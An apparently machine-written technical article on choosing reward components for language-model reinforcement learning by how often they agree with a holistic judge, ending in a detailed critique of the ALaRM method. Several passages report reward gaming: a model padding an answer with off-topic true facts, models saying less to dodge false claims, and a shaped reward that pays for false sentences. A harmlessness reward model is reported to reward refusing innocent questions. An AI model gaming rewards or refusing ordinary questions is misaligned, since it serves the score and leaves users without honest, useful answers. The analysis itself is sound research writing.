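# Filtering Reward Components by Agreement with an Overall Judge

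## Overall scores, aspect scores and why they conflict

Filtering reward components by agreement with an overall judge is a way of choosing which scores to use when training a language model. Late in training, most language models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer may have one score for the whole answer and others for particular properties, such as factual accuracy, coverage of the question and length. These scores often rank the same two answers in opposite orders. The filter keeps only the property scores that usually rank answers the same way as the overall score.

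### Learning a score from comparisons

Few people could say with confidence that an answer deserves 7.3 out of 10. Picking the better of two answers is easier, so the usual overall score comes from comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose one, and developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It outputs one number per answer. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the gap between two scores into a probability:

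P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If they are 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that an annotator picks the first answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the annotator picked the first answer and 1.17 if they picked the second. The larger loss leads training to change the scores more, lowering r₁ and raising r₂.

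Only the difference between two reward-model scores matters. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give a preference probability of 0.69, as does any other pair 0.8 apart. A reward-model score therefore means nothing on its own, and its size can't be compared with a count of grammar errors. But both can rank one answer above another, so agreement between them depends on whether they order pairs of answers the same way.

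Once trained, the reward model scores answers in place of the annotators. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the language model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

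### One verdict or several scores

A reward model of this kind is a holistic judge because it gives one overall verdict on an answer or a pair of answers. A general-purpose language model or a person asked to pick the better answer is also a holistic judge. Such verdicts are convenient, but Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) object in their survey of scoring methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that a single holistic score doesn't show which aspects of a response are strong or weak.

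An aspect reward scores one property of a response. It can come from a model trained to spot one type of error, or from ordinary software. In *ALARM*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a grammar checker and a count of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. An aspect reward can also come from a rubric criterion, a single written requirement that a language-model judge scores the response against. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question and scored answers by how many they covered, giving credit for optional points only if all the required ones were covered.

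Developers often combine overall scores with aspect scores. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method for making long answers more factual, adds an overall preference score, a format check and a length penalty to its main factual reward.

Scores also differ in which part of the response they cover. An outcome reward depends only on the end result, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem, while a process reward scores each intermediate step. If a student makes two mistakes that cancel out, the outcome reward is full marks, but a process reward can mark down both faulty steps. Process rewards require a person or a model to label every step.

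### What finer scores offer

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for training on detailed scores. Its main task was answering questions at length from supplied passages. Annotators marked the exact stretches of text that were wrong and named the type of error, and the researchers trained three reward models on these labels. The first scored each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, the second scored each sentence for false or unverifiable facts, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. For comparison, the researchers also trained a holistic reward model on overall preferences collected separately from the same pool of annotators.

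Annotators agreed more on the detailed labels than on overall preferences, and both tasks took about six minutes per question. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, while the overall preference model did so in 57.2%, not far above chance. The two models predicted different labels, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. Part of the gap probably reflects how hard it is for people to weigh two long answers with different faults, which is close to the point Wu and colleagues were making.

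Finer scores can also be given more often. A second experiment, on reducing toxic text, used the same toxicity classifier for both the coarse and the fine reward, so only the frequency differed. Training with one score for the whole text reduced average toxicity, measured on the worst of four samples per prompt, from 0.192 to 0.130. Training with a score after every sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the toxicity, reduced it to 0.081, in fewer training steps and with more fluent text. Sentence-level scores also let a developer find the sentence that caused a reward, such as one for factuality, to drop.

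On the question-answering task, annotators comparing overall quality preferred the model trained on the three detailed rewards in 30.5% of cases and the model trained on overall preferences in 24.5%. The rest were ties. The lead is modest, but the other model was trained on the same kind of overall judgment that the annotators were making.

The three rewards also conflicted. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became nearly 50% longer. The share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of sentence parts that passed the relevance model fell from 64% to 43%. Removing a reward altogether was worse. Without the relevance model, the language model copied long stretches of the source passages, and without the factuality model, its answers were short and relevant but often false. Each reward had limited the side effects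 of the others, so dropping one because it conflicts with the rest also does harm.

### How a total hides the conflict

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. This loses information, as an invented example shows. The question is "Why is the sea salty?" Answer A explains that rivers carry dissolved minerals off the land and that evaporation leaves them behind. Answer B makes both points, adds that vents on the sea floor also release minerals, and falsely claims that the Baltic is saltier than the Red Sea. In this example, factuality is the share of an answer's claims that are true, and completeness is the share of four expected points that it covers. Neither answer mentions the fourth point, that minerals also settle out as sediment. The length reward favours shorter answers.

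| | Factuality (weight 0.4) | Completeness (weight 0.4) | Length (weight 0.2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A wins by 0.06. Its lead on factuality and its deficit on completeness are equal in size and weight, so they cancel, and the whole margin comes from length, the component that was supposed to matter least. The totals of 0.78 and 0.72 don't show this. A third answer, as short as A, that touched on all four points but got half its claims wrong would also total 0.78. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO gives such answers the same advantage if the developer adds up the rewards before computing it, because the advantage then depends only on the sum.

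Normalising within the group adds a further distortion. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that when a group holds only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns a gap of any size into advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. A lead of 0.06 earned by brevity then affects the model's training as much as a lead of 0.6 earned by accuracy. They propose computing a separate advantage for each reward and adding those up instead. This preserves more of the difference between combinations of rewards, but opposite signs still cancel. In the example, A gets +0.71 for factuality, −0.71 for completeness and +0.71 for length, and the weighted total is 0.14.

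*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this loss as the size of the weighted total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. A value of 1 means that every reward pushes the model in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the rewards almost cancel out. For answer A, the value is 0.2. The model gets almost the same weak push from A as from an answer close to average on every count, although A was the better answer on two counts and the worse on the third.

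Factuality and completeness conflict in real training runs too. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with different rewards and everything else fixed. When they rewarded only answers with no unsupported sentences, the share of such answers rose from 0.214 to 0.412, but coverage of the checklist fell from 0.459 to 0.334, and the average answer shrank from 16 factual sentences to about 12. Saying less is an easy way to avoid false statements. Rewarding only coverage raised it to 0.546 but lowered the share of fully supported answers to 0.097.

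A weighted sum of the two rewards, with a small extra term for beating the original model's answer in a holistic comparison, reached 0.273 and 0.499. Both figures are above the starting point, so weighted sums can work, but both are well below what each reward achieved alone on its own measure.

Choosing the weights carefully has limited effect. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often optimizes the easier one regardless of the weights. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more basic obstacle in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. When two objectives pull the model's parameters in opposing directions, there may be no adjustment that improves both, and the weights then determine which objective gets worse.

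### Letting one signal choose the others

Filtering selects which signals go into the training reward instead of adding them all up. The developer picks one coarse signal, which gives little detail but is trusted enough to check more detailed ones, such as a holistic judge's score or a check of the final answer. A finer signal is included only if, over many pairs of answers, it mostly agrees with the coarse signal about which answer is better. The included signals then add detail to the overall direction set by the coarse signal.

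There is a decent case for giving a coarse overall score priority over narrow ones, because narrow scores are easy to game. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early training run in which the model, when asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. The answer was accurate and detailed but hardly addressed the question. The final reward included a language model's verdict on whether the whole answer was better than a reference answer, and a list of true facts about something else should fail that kind of check.

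The first of the filter's two assumptions is that the coarse signal is usually right. The 57.2% figure from 2023 casts some doubt on this, since detailed scores became attractive because overall judgments of long answers were so unreliable. Random errors don't necessarily defeat the filter. They move every aspect's agreement with the judge towards chance, but with enough pairs the more consistent aspects should still rank higher. More pairs don't average out a blind spot, which is a kind of error or merit that the judge systematically fails to reflect in its verdicts. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their holistic reward may constantly overlook or overvalue certain aspects, but leave the problem outside the scope of their paper.

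The other assumption, which does not follow from the first, is that when the coarse and fine signals disagree, the finer one is usually wrong. A judge could be right about nine pairs in ten and still be wrong about most of the pairs on which a factuality score contradicts it, if its errors are concentrated in pairs with false claims. Suppose a holistic judge compares the two answers about the sea and prefers B for its extra detail, but misses B's error about the Baltic, which is barely salty. The completeness reward agrees with the judge, and the factuality reward is penalized for disagreeing, even though it was right about the Baltic.

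## Measuring how often an aspect disagrees with the overall judge

The filter depends on how often an aspect reward and the holistic judge score different responses higher, which Lai and colleagues call the inconsistency. Calculating it requires only pairs of responses and two sets of scores, with no new annotation.

### Comparing preferences pair by pair

The language model writes two responses to each prompt, and the judge and the aspect reward both score them. The developer then subtracts the second response's score from the first's, once for each signal. A positive difference means that the signal prefers the first response, and a negative one means that it prefers the second. If the judge's difference is zero, there is no preference to check the aspect against, and the developer drops the pair. The inconsistency rate is the share of the remaining pairs on which the two differences have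 opposite signs:

inconsistency rate = D / (C + D + T)

The agreement rate is C / (C + D + T), where C is the number of pairs on which the aspect and the judge rank the same response higher, D is the number on which they rank different responses higher, and T is the number on which the judge ranks one response higher but the aspect scores are tied. For example, the aspect might be the share of a response's sentences that are factually correct.

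| Pair | Judge's scores | Factuality | Signs of the differences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8, 0.6 | 0.80, 0.60 | +, + | Same |
| 2 | 0.3, 1.1 | 0.75, 1.00 | −, − | Same |
| 3 | 2.0, 0.9 | 0.67, 0.83 | +, − | Opposite |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.7 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0, + | Dropped |
| 5 | 1.5, −0.4 | 1.00, 1.00 | +, 0 | Aspect ties |
| 6 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.50, 0.75 | −, − | Same |
| 7 | 1.6, 0.8 | 1.00, 0.80 | +, + | Same |
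| 8 | −0.3, 0.6 | 0.80, 0.60 | −, + | Opposite |
| 9 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.60, 0.80 | +, − | Opposite |
| 10 | 2.2, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.50 | +, + | Same |

Nine pairs remain after dropping pair 4. The signals disagree on three of them, so the inconsistency rate is 33%. They agree on five, or 56%. The aspect ties on pair 5, which accounts for the remaining 11%.

Lai and colleagues measured this before training. For question answering, they used the 3,853 training questions of QA-Feedback, the dataset from Wu and colleagues' main experiment. Their starting model answered each question once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and once with pure sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The judge was UltraRM-13B, a reward model they had not trained for the task, and the candidate aspects were relevance, factuality, completeness and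 length.

Factuality and relevance needed an extra step because their reward models score sentences or parts of sentences, not whole answers. Suppose each correct sentence earns 0.5 and each wrong one loses 0.5, the values Lai and colleagues used for factuality in training. An answer with five correct sentences and one wrong one totals 2.0, while an answer with two correct sentences and none wrong totals 1.0. For the comparison they therefore used the share of correct sentences, which puts the short answer ahead, 1.00 to 0.83. Since the sum and the share can rank answers differently, a low inconsistency for the share doesn't guarantee a low one for the sum.

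### Greedy and sampled answers

Pairing a greedy answer with a sampled one can make two signals look more alike than they are, because greedy answers tend to be better. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that greedy decoding beat sampling on most of the tasks they evaluated. In one comparison in *Entropy Regularization* (2026), greedy decoding solved 57.1% of the problems in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and sampling solved 52.4%.

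Suppose the judge and an aspect each prefer the greedy answer in 80% of pairs, but are otherwise independent. They both pick the greedy answer in 64% of pairs and both pick the sampled one in 4%, so they agree on 68%. If both answers in each pair were sampled, they would agree on 50%. The distortion can also lower agreement. An aspect that prefers the greedy answer in only 20% of pairs would agree with the judge on 32%, and would appear to be negatively related to it.

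Lai and colleagues also compared how often each reward preferred the greedy answer. The rates were similar for factuality and the holistic reward, and the researchers took this as further evidence that the two are consistent. But a shared preference for greedy answers raises agreement by itself, so the similar rates aren't independent evidence.

In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy decoding was 12 to 18 points less accurate than sampling for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill, because it made the model repeat itself endlessly. Almost any two sensible scores would both rank the repetitive answer lower.

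Sampling both answers in the same way avoids the problem and is closer to training, where the algorithm compares sampled answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that because a reward model scores only the current model's outputs during training, its accuracy on a benchmark of very different outputs may be misleading. By the same reasoning, an inconsistency rate measured before training may no longer hold once the model has changed.

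### Ties and rare errors

The tie in pair 5 of the example had little effect, but when an error is rare, almost every pair is a tie. Suppose a detector for invented quotations flags 2% of responses. It separates a pair only if exactly one of the two responses contains the error. If errors occur independently, that happens in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of pairs. A judge that can't detect invented quotations will prefer the flawed response in about half of those. The inconsistency rate depends almost entirely on how the developer handles the other 96%, which are ties.

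| Treatment of the aspect's ties | Judge always prefers the clean response | Judge is blind to the error | Judge always prefers the flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as no disagreement | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Drop | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Count as half a disagreement | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| Count as disagreement | 96% | 98% | 100% |

Lai and colleagues define a disagreement as a pair on which the judge prefers one response and the aspect prefers the other. A tie on the aspect doesn't count as a disagreement, so their rate belongs in the first row. A judge that always preferred invented quotations would still appear 96% consistent with the detector. An aspect that gave every response the same score would have an inconsistency of 0%, the best possible rate.

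Ties may have affected their translation experiment, where the grammar reward had the lowest inconsistency and was selected. After training, the translations averaged about 37 tokens and had grammar errors in about 1.2% of tokens, or roughly 0.44 errors per translation. More than half of the translations must therefore have had no errors. If errors fall independently, at least 30% of pairs would tie on grammar. An aspect that tied on 30% of pairs and ranked the rest at random would have an inconsistency of 35%, compared with 50% for one that ranked every pair at random. The competing aspects, readability and language confidence, have finer scales and should rarely tie. The untrained model's sampled translations probably contained more errors, so the effect may have been smaller, but ties alone could explain some of grammar's lead.

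Researchers who evaluate machine translation have long had the same difficulty with ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists the formulas that an annual workshop used to compare automatic metrics with human ratings. In 2013 the organisers dropped the metric's ties. From 2014 to 2016 their formula in effect gave half credit for them, and in several other years it counted them as errors. *MatrixReward* (2026), which has a language model compare responses on one dimension at a time, also splits a tie equally between the two responses.

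Deutsch and colleagues showed how to exploit these rules. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few buckets, its measured correlation with the human ratings rose by a large margin. Rounding had created ties on difficult cases, and the calculation left out any source sentence for which all the metric's scores were tied.

Dropping the judge's ties also means that an aspect can score equally good responses differently without affecting its inconsistency rate. Similarly, in another of their examples, a metric wrongly ranks six of 15 pairs with tied human scores, yet three of the workshop's formulas give it a perfect 1.0.

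It is better to report both the share of pairs that the aspect separates and the inconsistency among those pairs. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does something similar when it tests how stable rewards are, reporting the share of tied pairs separately from the share of separated pairs that keep their order. For the quotation detector and a blind judge, the two numbers would be 3.9% and 50%, which shows readers that the inconsistency was measured on few pairs.

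### Sampling error

A share p measured from n independent pairs has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With all 3,853 of Lai and colleagues' pairs and p near 50%, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 1.6 points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish most aspects.

The quotation detector would separate only about 150 of those pairs. The standard error would be 4.1 points, close to the 4% that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates for a 164-question test with 50% accuracy. For a measured rate of 50%, the 95% interval would run from about 42% to 58%, which doesn't rule out a judge that is slightly better than blind. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625 decisive pairs, or about 16,000 pairs in all.

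These figures assume independent pairs. If a developer draws ten pairs from each prompt, pairs from the same prompt tend to be similar, so they contain less information than ten pairs from different prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors that account for this clustering, and others for comparisons on the same items, which help when choosing between two aspects. Suppose two aspects have inconsistency rates of 30% and 33% on the same 3,853 pairs, and exactly one of them disagrees with the judge on 15% of the pairs. The standard error of the 3-point gap is 0.6 points. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples would give 1.1 points.

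### Correcting for chance

A raw rate should also be compared with chance. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compared candidate rewards by using each to pick one preferred and one rejected text from eight candidates. Two of the rewards picked the same pair on 14.2% of the inputs for which both yielded a pair. Random picks would match only 1.8% of the time, because there are 56 possible choices, so the two rewards agreed well above chance even though 14.2% seems low.

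Cohen's kappa builds the comparison into the measure:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two signals were independent but each gave each verdict at the same overall rate as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If there are no ties and the two responses appear in random order, p_e is about 50%. Kappa is then about twice the agreement rate minus one, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.6.

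Kappa is more useful for greedy-versus-sampled pairs. In the earlier example, both signals preferred the greedy answer 80% of the time and agreed on 68% of pairs. Expected agreement is also 68%, so kappa is correctly 0. This works only if the developer labels the answers "greedy" and "sampled". If the developer instead labels them "first" and "second" in shuffled order, expected agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to an inflated 0.36.

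Published gaps between agreement and kappa can be hard to interpret. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language-model judges against human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement but a kappa of 0.51, and every other judge had a gap at least as large. Ties probably account for much of the gap, because the agreement figure leaves out pairs that people tied and kappa appears to include them. Norman et al. attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance agreement would have to be 69% to explain it, and it is only 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that 50% chance agreement would give.

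When errors are rare, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high. If a judge and a detector each flag 2% of responses, they will agree on about 96% of responses by chance, so a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for rule-breaking by coding agents, reports that one judge's kappa was 0.85 on one type of violation and just below zero on two others. It attributes the lowest scores largely to the rarity of some violations, since raw agreement there was high. For the same reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected measures.

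### Close calls

Comparing signs ignores the size of the judge's preference. In the table, pair 9 counts as a full disagreement although the judge's scores differ by only 0.1. If the judge is a reward model with a Bradley–Terry scale, that gap corresponds to a 52% chance that an annotator would prefer the first response, while the gap of 1.9 in pair 5 corresponds to an 87% chance.

A developer can set a minimum margin or give close calls less weight. Requiring a gap of at least 0.5 removes pair 9 and lowers the inconsistency rate from 33% to 25%. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, gives a weight of 0.3 to judgments that its language-model judges rate as close. With that weight for pair 9, the rate is 28%. Both methods reduce the effect of the judge's noise, but they also remove evidence about the pairs where finer detail would be most useful.

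If a language-model judge gives only a verdict and no score, swapping the order of the responses is a rough way to test the margin, since a verdict that changes with the order shows a weak preference at best. When Lai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to evaluate their trained models, they counted a comparison only if it gave the same winner in both orders.

### From correlation to agreement

Papers often report the correlation between two rewards and not their agreement rate. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the differences between two independently drawn responses have the same correlation, and the chance that these differences share a sign is:

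agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The arcsine is in radians. The formula restates a standard result that *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives for Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A correlation of 0 gives 50% agreement, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.8 gives 80%. Reaching 90% takes a correlation of 0.95. Applying an increasing transformation to either score doesn't change the order of the responses, so the result also holds for any scores that such transformations would make jointly normal, as *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) states.

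In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used pairs of reward models for different objectives to score responses from a fine-tuned language model, before any training on the rewards. They reported each pair's agreement rate and Spearman correlation, which uses ranks in place of scores, so we can check the predicted agreement against the reported rate. For normal data, a Spearman correlation ρ converts to an ordinary one by r = 2 sin(πρ/6). For helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, ρ is −0.652, so r is −0.670 and the predicted agreement is 26.6%. The reported figure is 26.0%. Lee and colleagues did not make this comparison. The predictions in the table are new calculations from their correlations.

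| Objectives and dataset | Spearman correlation | Predicted agreement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful, HH-RLHF | −0.652 | 26.6% | 26.0% |
| Harmless and helpful, BeaverTails | −0.657 | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| Humorous and helpful, BeaverTails | −0.431 | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Humorous and helpful, HH-RLHF | −0.351 | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Good summary and faithful, TL;DR | −0.191 | 43.6% | 43.6% |
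| Good summary (second model) and faithful, TL;DR | −0.185 | 43.8% | 43.8% |

All six predictions are within 0.6 points. For continuous scores like these, a developer who knows the correlation can estimate the agreement rate well. The formula fails for the quotation detector, whose scores take only two values.

If harmlessness were the judge and helpfulness the aspect, the inconsistency rate on HH-RLHF would be 74%, and the filter would drop helpfulness. Random noise can only move a rate towards 50%, so the two reward models systematically disagree. But the figure is specific to these models. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model rewarded refusals to answer even innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a different harmlessness model penalized them.

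The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness also depends on which responses are compared. Pooling responses from many prompts makes it more negative, because refusals of dangerous requests score high on harmlessness and low on helpfulness. The filter needs the correlation among responses to the same prompt.

### When a judge contradicts itself

In the literature, "reward inconsistency" also refers to a fault within a single reward model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested for it with pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models, and its partner asks for those in additive ones. For the first prompt, a consistent reward model should score "cyan, magenta and yellow" higher than "red, green and blue". Reward models built on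 LLaMA-7B chose the matching answer in 53.6% of cases on average, and people did so in 82.8%. The test doesn't involve a second signal, so a reward model can fail it and still have a low inconsistency rate with some aspect.

Two models can also be similarly accurate but differ widely in self-consistency. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reports that a Qwen3 model that ranked whole lists of responses picked the better of two 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the best dedicated reward model. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, its ranking consistency was 16.3%, against 58.0% for the dedicated model. Repeating an identical comparison may not reveal such a fault. Norman and colleagues found two judges that each gave nearly the same verdicts on every run but strongly favoured responses in one position.

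When a judge contradicts itself, it limits how well any aspect can agree with it. If an aspect would agree with a stable judge on 80% of pairs, and the judge's verdict flips at random on 20% of them, the measured agreement falls to 68%. A judge that compares responses directly can also have circular preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a model that was asked whom to sacrifice. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Numerical scores can't be circular, so no aspect reward could match all three choices.

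## Selecting one aspect and training with it: the ALaRM method

The idea of screening aspect rewards by their inconsistency with an overall judge comes from ALaRM, a training method that Lai and colleagues at Fudan University published in August 2024. Their rule is a component filter, which keeps or drops a whole aspect reward before training starts. They wanted what they call a "copilot" for the holistic reward, which they considered roughly right but too noisy to guide a model to the best answers. They expected an aspect reward that mostly agrees with the holistic reward to make the training signal more stable, and one that often disagrees to make it less stable.

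During training, ALaRM counts the chosen aspect only for responses that the judge already scores highly. This restriction matters as much as the choice of aspect for interpreting the results.

### The two tasks

The first task was answering the QA-Feedback questions. Lai and colleagues started from T5-large, a small model already fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written examples. They reused Wu and colleagues' models to score relevance, factuality and completeness, and counted tokens to measure length. Factuality was clearly the least inconsistent with the judge, so they kept only that aspect.

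The second task was translating European Parliament speeches from Spanish to English, with 63,000 training examples and another small model, mT5-base. All three candidates came from ordinary software. LanguageTool marks grammatical errors word by word, Lingua estimates how likely a text is to be in a given language ("language confidence"), and Textstat calculates how hard a text is to read. The filter selected grammar, though tied scores may have contributed to that choice.

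Lai and colleagues plotted the inconsistency rates in a chart but did not give the exact values. In both tasks, they used UltraRM-13B as the judge to select the aspects, train the models and, in part, evaluate the models.

### The training reward

The algorithm was PPO, an older relative of GRPO that compares each response with a learned estimate of its expected reward instead of with a group average. Before training, Lai and colleagues normalised the judge's scores. They subtracted the mean score of the starting model's sampled responses and divided by the standard deviation, so a normalised score h of 1 means one standard deviation better than the starting model's average. The reward then depends on whether h reaches a threshold t:

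reward = w·h, if h is below t

reward = w·h + σ(a₁) + σ(a₂) + …, otherwise

Here w is the weight on the judge's score, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the aspect's scores for each sentence or token. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), is the same curve that the Bradley–Terry formula uses, and it turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The threshold was 0.6 for question answering and 0.5 for translation, which in each case let through about the top 30% of the starting model's responses. The weights, found by trial, were 5 and 3. (The formula assumes that the weight applies on both sides of the threshold, which the paper doesn't spell out.)

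The sigmoid is needed because the raw factuality scores, 0.5 for a correct sentence and −0.5 for a wrong one, can add up to less than zero. Without it, a response that barely passed the threshold with mostly false sentences could get a lower reward than one that barely failed. The sigmoid makes every aspect score positive, so passing the threshold always adds to the reward.

It also means that false sentences pay. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62 and the sigmoid of −0.5 is 0.38, so above the threshold each true sentence adds 0.62 to the reward and each false one adds 0.38. Three invented answers show the effect:

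| Answer | Judge's score h | Sentences | 5 × h | Factuality part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 2 true | 5.00 | 1.24 | 6.24 |
| Y | 0.8 | 2 true, 4 false | 4.00 | 2.76 | 6.76 |
| Z | 0.5 | 4 true | 2.50 | none | 2.50 |

The judge prefers X to Y, and X also has a larger share of true sentences (100% against 33%). But Y gets the higher training reward, because its four false sentences add 1.51. With the raw scores of 0.5 and −0.5, the reward would have been 6 for X and 3 for Y. Z is entirely true, but this adds nothing to its reward because the judge's score is too low.

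The shaped reward gives 0.50 for every sentence, plus 0.12 if the sentence is true and minus 0.12 if it is false. Correcting a false sentence raises the reward by 0.24, and adding another false one raises it by 0.38. Only the judge's score, which has a weight of 5, can offset this gain. Adding a false sentence therefore increases the total reward unless it lowers the judge's score by more than 0.08 standard deviations or pushes the answer below the threshold, and neither will happen if the judge doesn't detect the error.

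So the filter rejected length as an aspect, but the sigmoid then reintroduced much of it. Lai and colleagues could instead have added the share of true sentences, the quantity they used for selection. That would also have kept the reward positive, and a false sentence would have lowered it.

### How much longer the responses became

The reported answer lengths show no runaway padding. Answers averaged 87.8 tokens after training on the holistic reward alone and 97.6 with ALaRM, an 11% increase, and the share of sentences that passed the factuality model also rose slightly. The bonus had a limited effect because it applied only above the threshold, the judge's score had a large weight, training was short, and no answer could exceed 200 tokens.

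The sigmoid is also unlikely to explain the extra ten tokens. A plain weighted sum of the two rewards produced answers of 98.5 tokens, and factuality alone, which Lai and colleagues used without the sigmoid, produced answers of 116.8. Summing a score over sentences encourages length even when false sentences lower the total, as long as most sentences are true. If three quarters of sentences pass, the average sentence adds 0.25 with the raw scores and 0.56 with the shaped ones.

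The numbers are more extreme in translation. The grammar reward gives −1 to each token with an error and 0 to every other token, and Lai and colleagues applied the sigmoid to the zeros as well. Each correct token therefore gets 0.50 and each incorrect one 0.27. A typical translation of 37 tokens gets about 18 from the grammar part but under 3 from the judge's part, assuming the reported average score of about 0.92. Adding a correct token raises the reward by 0.50, more than twice the 0.23 gained by correcting an error.

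Translations averaged 37.0 tokens with ALaRM and 36.7 with the holistic reward alone, so the model hardly exploited this. The source sentence largely fixes the length of a translation, and padding would probably lower the judge's score. But if the length barely changes, the grammar part is close to a constant 18 that the model gets for passing the threshold. Taken literally, the settings reward the translation model mostly for satisfying UltraRM and only slightly for grammar.

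### Results against the alternatives

Lai and colleagues compared ALaRM with training on the holistic reward alone, on the selected aspect alone, and on a weighted sum of the two. They trained each version with three random seeds and compared the results in pairs, using three measures: UltraRM's score, the aspect's own error rate, and the preference of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an outside evaluator that played no part in selection or training. Win rates leave out ties. For question answering, the averages were:

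| Trained on | Mean judge's score | Sentences rated correct | Length in tokens | Average win rate by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic reward | 0.608 | 73.6% | 87.8 | 43.07% ± 1.81 |
| Factuality | 0.538 | 75.2% | 116.8 | 53.40% ± 4.21 |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 73.8% | 98.5 | 49.44% ± 5.93 |
| ALaRM | 0.617 | 75.2% | 97.6 | 54.08% ± 2.18 |

ALaRM matched factuality-only training on factuality and slightly exceeded holistic-only training on the judge's score. This is the best evidence for the method, since the weighted sum did neither. But the lead on the judge's score was only 0.009, which is under one hundredth of a standard deviation if the means use the normalised scale, and UltraRM rated ALaRM's answer higher than the holistic-only model's in only 50.94% ± 0.48 of cases.

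If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three seeds, the 95% interval for an average is about two and a half times as wide as the ± range. On that assumption, ALaRM clearly beat the holistic reward alone in the outside evaluator's comparisons, with a win rate of 59.06% ± 1.87. Its win rate of 53.96% ± 5.94 against the weighted sum could easily be chance.

ALaRM did no better than training on factuality alone when GPT-3.5 Turbo, the outside evaluator, compared the two. It preferred the factuality-only model by 50.77% to 49.23%, with a spread of 4.01, which is a draw, even though that model was trained without the holistic reward that ALaRM is built around. The factuality-only model also beat the holistic-only model by 55.88% to 44.11%. By GPT-3.5 Turbo's preferences, then, most of the gain over holistic training seems to come from adding factuality, and much less from the threshold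 or from keeping the holistic reward. ALaRM's answers were shorter and scored better with UltraRM, which a developer might still value.

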